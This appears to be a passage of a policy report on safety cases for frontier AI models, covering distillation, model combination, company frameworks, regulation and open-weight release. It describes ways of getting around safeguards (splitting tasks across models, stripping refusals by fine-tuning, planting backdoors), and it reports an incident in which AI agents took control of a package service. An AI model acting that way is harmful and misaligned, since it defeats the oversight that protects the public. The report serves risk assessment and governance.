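An attacker can also combine models without training any of them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which Kaunismaa and colleagues build on, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) divided malicious tasks into parts and sent each part to the model best suited to it. The combination completed tasks that neither a frontier model nor an open-weight one could complete alone. For example, a frontier model might do the difficult but innocent parts, while an open-weight model without refusals does the openly harmful ones.

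*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al., 2024) makes a related point about users who break a question into harmless pieces. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite it, along with Narayanan and Kapoor, for the view that researchers should not measure safety one output or one model at a time.

Distillation differs from this kind of combination mainly in when the attacker needs the teacher. An attacker who divides up a task needs access to both models during the attack, so the provider can still interrupt it by closing the attacker's account. After distillation, the attacker needs only the student and can run it in private for as long as they like.

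Combining models may matter most when one of them lacks dangerous knowledge because its developers filtered the training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biology questions well when the prompt supplied the missing facts. An unfiltered open-weight model could supply those facts, and a more capable filtered model could do the reasoning. Two models that each score below a danger threshold could therefore exceed it together.

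### What leakage does to each argument

Someone who steals M's weights gets all of M's capability at once. Distillation transfers part of it, and that part can grow as attackers collect more answers, better open-weight models appear, or the developer improves M. A deployment-specific argument therefore weakens gradually. Suppose M's contained risk is 0.1%, students trained on M's answers add 0.05 percentage points, and the accepted limit is 0.3%. The total is 0.15%, so the argument still holds. If a better open-weight model raises the students' contribution to 0.25 points, the total is 0.35% and the argument fails, even though nobody has stolen the weights or broken a classifier.

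The developer should include this premise in the safety case and test it. It could give testers an ordinary account and a realistic query budget, and have them train the best open-weight model on the answers M gives with all its safeguards on. It would then measure the trained model on the dangerous tasks. A score well below the threshold would support the premise, but the developer would need to repeat the test when it released a stronger M or when someone published a better open-weight model.

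If the student scored too high, the developer could restrict advanced scientific help to vetted users, as Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest. In their experiments, harmless answers helped much less when they came from a more distant field, so a fairly narrow restriction might be enough. The restriction would still affect honest users, because the restricted questions would be harmless. It also wouldn't affect answers people had already collected. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, similarly argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each new generation of American models they distil.

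A weights-level claim about M has to cover distillation, because the claim applies to anything an adversary can train from M's weights. But testers usually fine-tune M and measure its own score, which does not show how much M could improve another model. For the claim to cover capability that leaves through M's outputs, testers must also use M to write training data for other models, grade their answers and work beside them on the dangerous tasks.

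For example, M's biology score of 40 is below the threshold of 50. Suppose an open-weight model scores 35 alone, 44 after training on M's answers and 53 when it works with M. The claim about M's weights then fails, even though M could never reach 50 alone. Testers should also measure the open-weight model with other available partners. If it scored 53 with several of them, M would add little marginal risk, but the absolute risk would still be too high.

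Publishing M's weights would make this testing more important. Someone who has downloaded M can generate as many answers as their computers allow, read all its reasoning and record the exact probabilities M assigns to each word, which many API providers no longer reveal. Only the adversary's computing power therefore limits the query budget in a weights-level claim.

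## What do developers' policies and laws ask for?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for severe risks from their models. Broadly, a company first tests what a model can do without safeguards. If the model does too well, the company then has to argue that a particular deployment is safe. But the test often covers fewer adversaries than a safety claim about the weights would, and the company decides most of the details. European and Californian laws leave many of the same details to the company.

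### Thresholds and tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three fields and sets two capability levels in each, High and Critical.

| Field | What a model at High can do | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help a novice create a known weapon | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
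| Cyber | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities | The same, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Security controls |

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy because of the models' limitations, which is an inability argument. Once a model reaches High capability, the argument becomes specific to the deployment, because OpenAI has to judge how likely severe harm is with that deployment's safeguards in place. Self-improvement is an exception, because OpenAI treats High capability there mainly as a warning to prepare for Critical.

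The biology threshold compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline does not move, it avoids the problem with a series of releases that each add only three points to what other models can do. But the policy lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to conclude that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

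For its capability tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best scaffolding it has. It matches its testing effort to the access attackers will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add when it plans to release the weights. This is sensible for a deployment behind an API, but the result may not cover someone who steals the weights. The hypothetical model M scored 30 in biology after testers removed its refusals, and 37 after they also trained it in biology. If the policy's High level began at 35, M would fall below it on the first test and above it on the second. A developer that ran only the first test would not have to give M the security that the policy requires at High, although a thief could retrain M to that level.

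If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's policy requires the company to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or use a cautious upper bound on the model's true score. The policy doesn't explain how to calculate the bound, which is the allowance e in the formula for how long a test result lasts.

Anthropic's policy used to require something closer to a weights-level claim. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, required testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and to test models without the training that makes them refuse. If these tests showed that a model lacked a dangerous capability, that finding would still apply after a theft, as long as the thief had no better methods than the testers.

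Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from Critical Capability Levels, the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. Since the September 2025 version, the company has planned to review a safety case before the external launch of any model that reaches one of these levels. For the levels concerned with AI research, it also planned a review before large-scale internal use. As in OpenAI's framework, the capability level comes first and the review second, and here the review is explicitly of a safety case.

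### What happens above the threshold

At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement comes before any argument about a specific deployment.

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of this rule. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that some training and testing of Astra met the company's stricter security requirements and could go ahead, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and began to release it that week.

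This complied with the rule if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. The 2025 policy had left OpenAI to write that standard, and OpenAI did so while already developing the model it would apply to. A stricter rule would have required OpenAI to write the standard before training any model that might reach the Critical level.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the original Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of protections at each capability level, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide them in time. Transformer reported in February 2026 that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

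Anthropic's current policy relies more on periodic reports. Anthropic said its Risk Reports would describe how a model's capabilities, the threats and the protections fit together, and would estimate the overall risk. Such a report resembles a deployment-specific argument made for the whole company. It can reflect more evidence than a single test score, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the report should have led Anthropic to stop.

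The companies also differ on what triggers a new assessment. OpenAI assesses new frontier models and significant changes in how it deploys existing ones, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights. That is the right trigger for a deployment-specific argument, because such a change can make one of the argument's premises false. Anthropic plans a new Risk Report every three to six months, which better suits an inability argument that expires as methods improve. A developer that relies on both kinds of argument needs both triggers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* describes a more general aim, which is to detect dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life.

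Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and revised a capability threshold in at least one of them. Anyone who claims that a model is below a threshold therefore has to state which version of the policy they mean.

### Internal use and training

When the Hugging Face incident happened, OpenAI's policy already required safeguards against misalignment before staff could widely use a model rated High in cyber. In practice, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal coding agents and frontier training runs, and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models.

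In late September 2026 OpenAI extended the idea of a safety case to training itself. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

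The argument would have three parts:

- Alignment training, to make misbehaviour less likely. Developers would repair tasks that reward cheating, and set limits on how often a model may recognise a test before training has to stop.
- Containment, in sandboxes that the developer keeps attacking with its own models.
- Monitoring, with an automatic pause if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

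卜 describes the review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The developer must also be ready to pause every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a software vulnerability, might invalidate the case. This rule would have applied on July 5, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of the package service.

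A safety case for training is harder to keep valid than one for a finished product, because the weights change while the case is in force. The formula for how long a test result lasts applies here too, with K, the highest cyber score that the sandbox can hold, in place of the danger threshold. If K were 80, M scored 70, testers might have missed 4 points and training added 2 points a week, the case would need a review within:

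(80 − 70 − 4) / 2 = 3 weeks. Nobody can yet measure K well. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the sandbox, which gives some evidence, but the next checkpoint may be stronger than those models.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. In November, OpenAI partly connected these stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases and holds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring and keeps the model off the live internet. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

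Making a separate safety case for each stage is better than making one at launch, because each stage has its own premises. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted whether the September proposal would be enough but thought fully implementing it would be a very large improvement.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for systems and for models. The duties on a system depend mostly on its purpose, so software that ranks job applicants must meet stricter rules than software that recommends films. The duties on a general-purpose model apply to its provider regardless of what customers build with it.

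The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the computers it runs on. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training data. If M's developer trained its one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the total would be:

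6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

M is therefore 12 times over the line before anyone has tested it. The line only determines who has to make a safety argument.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign agree to elicit a model's capabilities with methods at least as good as those the relevant attackers could realistically use, including fine-tuning where appropriate. They also agree to match the tools and scaffolding of the model's expected use. The first requirement is close to worst-case elicitation within an adversary budget B, and the second tests a deployment.

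Under the Code, a signatory also sets risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for poor elicitation and for improvements after the test. Its safeguards have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how it releases the model. An open-weight developer therefore cannot rely on refusal training that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples would undo. But the Code gives no figure for the margin or the acceptable risk, so two signatories could test equally capable models and reach different decisions.

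Security is part of the same argument. Signatories protect the weights only until they publish or delete them, and they need not follow the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one already free to download.

The rules are weakest on modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.055% as many tokens as pre-training, so it was about 600 times too small to count. Someone who removes a model's refusals or restores a filtered skill will rarely reach the threshold. The threshold is reasonable for the thousands of companies that make harmless adjustments, but it means the original developer has to anticipate dangerous modifications in its own tests.

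The Act can also exclude purely internal use if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A research model that a company never intends to release might therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to a weaker model on sale.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers internal use more directly. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and secure unreleased weights. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

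The company still chooses what the framework contains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, applies to models it has deployed externally, and to internal deployments only in some cases, for risks that result from circumventing oversight. Two companies could therefore obey the same law while assessing different sets of internal models.

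Under the Californian law, a model's answer does not count towards catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. In an argument about marginal risk, a developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's open-weight model. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this rule stops developers from justifying each new model by pointing to those already released.

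The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would also have covered some distilled models. A student trained on a frontier model's outputs would have counted as a frontier model if its training cost more than $5 million. This threshold might have covered a commercial rival's model, but not a student trained on 5,000 chemistry answers. The governor signed the bill after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's approach.

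### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The people who decide whether the safety argument is good enough therefore work for or oversee the company that wants to release the model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, similarly criticizes Google DeepMind's policy for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. It welcomes a stricter security standard but finds the new governance section thin.

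Defenders of this flexibility reply that developers cannot write good rules for capabilities they do not yet understand. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay supporting Anthropic's change, adds that the company had always been able to revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. It also means outsiders should not have treated the promise as a fixed premise in a safety argument.

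The companies' choices matter more because, as GovAI notes, their policies were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and Europe. Under California's law, a company can be penalized for not following its own framework. A vague framework gives the company less to violate, although the company must publish its reasons if it makes material changes to the framework.

Developers may lose some of this discretion. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. These evaluators can check whether a premise is true, but OpenAI still decides what to do if it is false. According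 to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross one. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives a probability of pᵢ to each of n tokens in turn, its perplexity is:

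exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity measures the weights, so classifiers and account checks do not affect it. But it misses much of what elicitation adds. GPT-6 Astra's score on the puzzle games depended heavily on its scaffolding, but its perplexity on a fixed text would have been the same with either scaffold. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI has not settled who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do.

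## Which argument suits which kind of release?

The way a developer releases a model limits which safety arguments it can make, whatever company policy or the law requires. A developer can use a deployment-specific argument only while it controls the things the argument's premises describe.

### From internal use to download

The safety argument for a model used only by the developer's own staff is deployment-specific, because the developer controls the users, network, tools and monitoring. The developer can stop the model within minutes, though it can't undo a theft or an attack that has already happened. Much of the argument concerns what the model might do on its own, because the developer knows who its users are.

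If the developer also gives selected partners access, it no longer controls the users' aims or how well they protect their accounts. It can still log what they do and close an account. The safety argument is still specific to the deployment, but it now needs evidence about the partners. A partner with its own copy of the weights could keep it after the contract ends, so the developer would also have to vouch for that partner's security and honesty.

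Partner access can also be a stage before a wider release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models with the strongest cyber skills. Once Z.AI published the weights, it could no longer support the release with an argument about who its partners were.

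Anyone can open an account with a public service, so the safety argument depends more on classifiers, account checks and quick responses. The developer can still see misuse and act on it. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had misused Claude, including in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Even if the developer withdraws the service, it can't take back exploits that people have written with the model or answers they have collected for distillation.

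Some services also let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers without receiving the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections in this way, but they point out that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access. The provider can't rely on the model's refusals here. Its argument has to cover every version that a customer could make:

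R(w′, d₀) ≤ τ, for every w′ that a customer can train through the service.

A safety claim about a fine-tuning service resembles a claim about the weights, except that the provider sets the training budget. If the service accepts at most 50 million tokens of training data, testers can try to make the model dangerous with that much data, and the provider can lower the limit if they succeed. Screening the data for harmful examples would not be enough, because students in the chemical weapons experiment improved by training on harmless chemistry. The provider therefore still needs classifiers around the retrained model.

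A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls permanently. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a provider's safeguards are then "no longer universally enforceable", so organisations that run the model may have to supply their own. A hospital could make a sound deployment-specific argument for its own copy, but that argument would not cover anyone else's. The hospital would also have to check that its copy was the unaltered original. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model using only a public dataset and a rented processor.

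A mistake about a model's safety can do much more harm if the weights are public, because a download can't be undone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone finds a way to make a model dangerous after its release, and that this would cause $5 million of harm a month. If the developer could withdraw the model after a month, the expected harm would be $0.5 million. If the weights were public and the harm continued for two years, it would be $12 million.

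### What remains after a download

Of the four types of safety argument, control and trustworthiness fail once people can download the weights, as they do after a theft, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards or retrain the model. Deference relies on the judgment of an AI adviser, which would still need grounds for thinking that the published model was safe. The remaining type is inability, which is the basis of a safety claim about a model's weights.

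Toh and Jain doubt that even this is possible for the most capable models. They argue that a safety evaluation of a published model does not transfer to the versions other people make from it. That is true of a test that measures refusals, but in a worst-case test the evaluators try to make the most dangerous of those versions themselves, so the result can cover the others if their makers stay within the budget B.

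If the weights-level claim fails, the developer can still argue that publishing the model would change little because attackers already have something as good. This is an argument from marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

A developer might also say that the benefits outweigh the harm. Goemans and colleagues treat benefits as part of the decision about how much risk is acceptable. Under that approach, a large benefit may justify a higher limit τ, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

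### Marginal risk

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little after publishing the weights. The marginal risk argument is sound if attackers can already get an equally dangerous model, because withholding another one would deprive honest users of it without protecting anyone.

How much a release adds depends on which models count as already available. Suppose model M scores 70 in cyber, the best open-weight model scores 20, and a rival's closed model scores 90 without its safeguards. M adds 50 points to what attackers can download. It adds nothing beyond the rival's model without safeguards, but attackers can't easily use that version. A developer should therefore count a closed model only at the level attackers can reach through its safeguards.

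Small steps can also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. The table shows four open-weight models from Epoch AI's data.

| Open-weight model | Release | Index score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
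| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

A rule that allowed each new model to score up to four points above the last would have permitted all of these steps. They add up to 5.8 points, about 70% of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The margin of error on each score is several points, so each developer could have described its model as roughly level with the one before. The index measures general capability rather than danger, but dangerous-capability scores could rise in the same way.

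Marginal-risk arguments can also understate harm when developers count each other's planned releases. If three companies each plan to publish an equally dangerous model next month, each can claim that its marginal risk is close to zero because the other two will publish anyway, even though the three releases together cause all of the harm. A developer should therefore compare its model only with models that are already public, and should also set an absolute limit on risk that stays the same from one release to the next.

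### How much time does restriction buy?

Even if a developer keeps a model closed, others may release the weights of an equally capable one. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough estimate of how long keeping a model closed delays wide access to its capabilities.

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model available was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the earlier one. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their best closed models.

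In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, NIST's testing centre, published similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for GLM-5.3.

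| Test | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: general capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI: cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI: short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI: short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI: long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI: cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

On one long simulated attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older, so its lag there was longer than AISI's headline range. The lag can be much shorter on a narrow task. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, about two months after Mythos Preview appeared. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, and it cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in closed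 models' cyber skills in April.

A short delay may still be worth having. Suppose that open access would cause h of extra harm a month and bring b of extra benefit, and that setting up the restrictions costs c. A delay of L months is worth its cost if:

L × (h − b) > c

If h is $30 million, b is $10 million and c is $60 million, the delay has to last more than three months to produce a net gain. A four-month delay would gain $20 million, while a two-month delay would lose $20 million. If b were larger than h, a longer delay would increase the loss.

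The formula leaves out what defenders can do during the lag. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A browser maker that had seen a closed model do this months earlier could have used those months to speed up the delivery of its updates.

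The lag may also change. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. That could keep Chinese open models behind. China might also restrict open releases. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. If the main publishers of open models stopped, keeping M closed could delay wide access by years.

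### The case for and against open release

Open-weight models are cheap to run, and users can adapt them and keep their own data private. At the developers' list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The bank Revolut reported that its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Some safety research also needs access to the weights.

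There is also a political argument for open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for them is to prevent a mass concentration of power (reported in *Media Monitor*, 2026). The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security.

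Defenders sometimes need these models too. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'.

The main argument against open release is that attackers also get the low prices and freedom from safeguards, and nobody can take the model back from them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos adds that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

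The two sides agree on more than their public dispute suggests. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Most of the benefits of open models do not require dangerous capabilities. For example, a bank's programmers can save money with a model that is poor at writing exploits. Hugging Face's case is harder, because a defender may need the same skills that make a model dangerous. A provider could approve defenders for restricted access, but it would have to do so before an attack, while they still have time to apply.

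The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a compromise in which American developers regularly publish capable open-weight versions of their models, after independent risk evaluations, in return for some protection from antitrust law. The evaluations matter more than the schedule, because M would be just as good at cyberattacks after a year's delay. Publishing it would become safer only if defences had improved or attackers already had an equally capable model.

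### The choice for M

M's developer can make a weights-level claim about biology. The claim lasts six months, given the earlier allowance for methods the testers missed, so if the developer offers M as a service, it has to retest M before the six months end.

In cyber, the developer needs a deployment-specific argument that includes the security of the weights. Suppose it accepts a total risk of 0.3% and has good evidence for the following estimates from the earlier examples. The contained risk is 0.1%, students trained on M's answers add 0.05 percentage points, and states that steal M add another 0.05. Criminals have a 2% chance of stealing M, which would raise the risk to 5%. The total is:

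0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% + 0.05% + 0.05% ≈ 0.298%

The developer may therefore offer M as a public service, though with almost no room for error. It must not publish the weights, because the risk would then be about 8%, as it was in the earlier example after a thief published them. An argument from marginal risk doesn't justify publishing them either, because the best open-weight model scores only 20.

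We now change only the criminals' chance of stealing M. For comparison, we assume that limiting M to selected partners would reduce the contained risk to 0.02% and prevent distillation.

| Criminals' chance of theft | Total risk as a public service | Total risk with selected partners | Acceptable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.30% (just below the limit) | 0.17% | Either |
| 3% | 0.35% | 0.22% | Selected partners only |
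| 10% | 0.69% | 0.57% | Neither |

At 3%, the developer has to withdraw the public service but can keep serving its partners. At 10%, even internal use would exceed the limit, because theft by criminals alone contributes 0.5%. To keep M at all, the developer would have to improve its security.

Lowering M's cyber score to 20 would not be enough to justify releasing the weights for download, because the biology claim would still expire after six months and the weights would remain public.

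### What each argument costs

While the weights stay closed, a weights-level claim is optional. For a download, the developer has to pay for the whole claim before release.

| Route | Cost of a deployment-specific argument | Cost of a weights-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Sandboxes, monitoring and weight security | Worst-case tests, repeated as methods improve |
| Selected partners | The same, plus vetting and account checks; other honest users go without the model | The same tests |
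| Public service | Classifiers, account checks, round-the-clock staff and weight security; some honest requests fail | The same tests |
| Service with fine-tuning | The costs of a public service, plus screening customers' data and testing retrained versions | The same tests, with a budget beyond the service's own limits to cover theft |
| Download | Unavailable to the developer; each organisation that runs the model pays for its own safeguards | Tests against the strongest expected attackers, and a margin for the whole period; the developer has to withhold or weaken models that fail |
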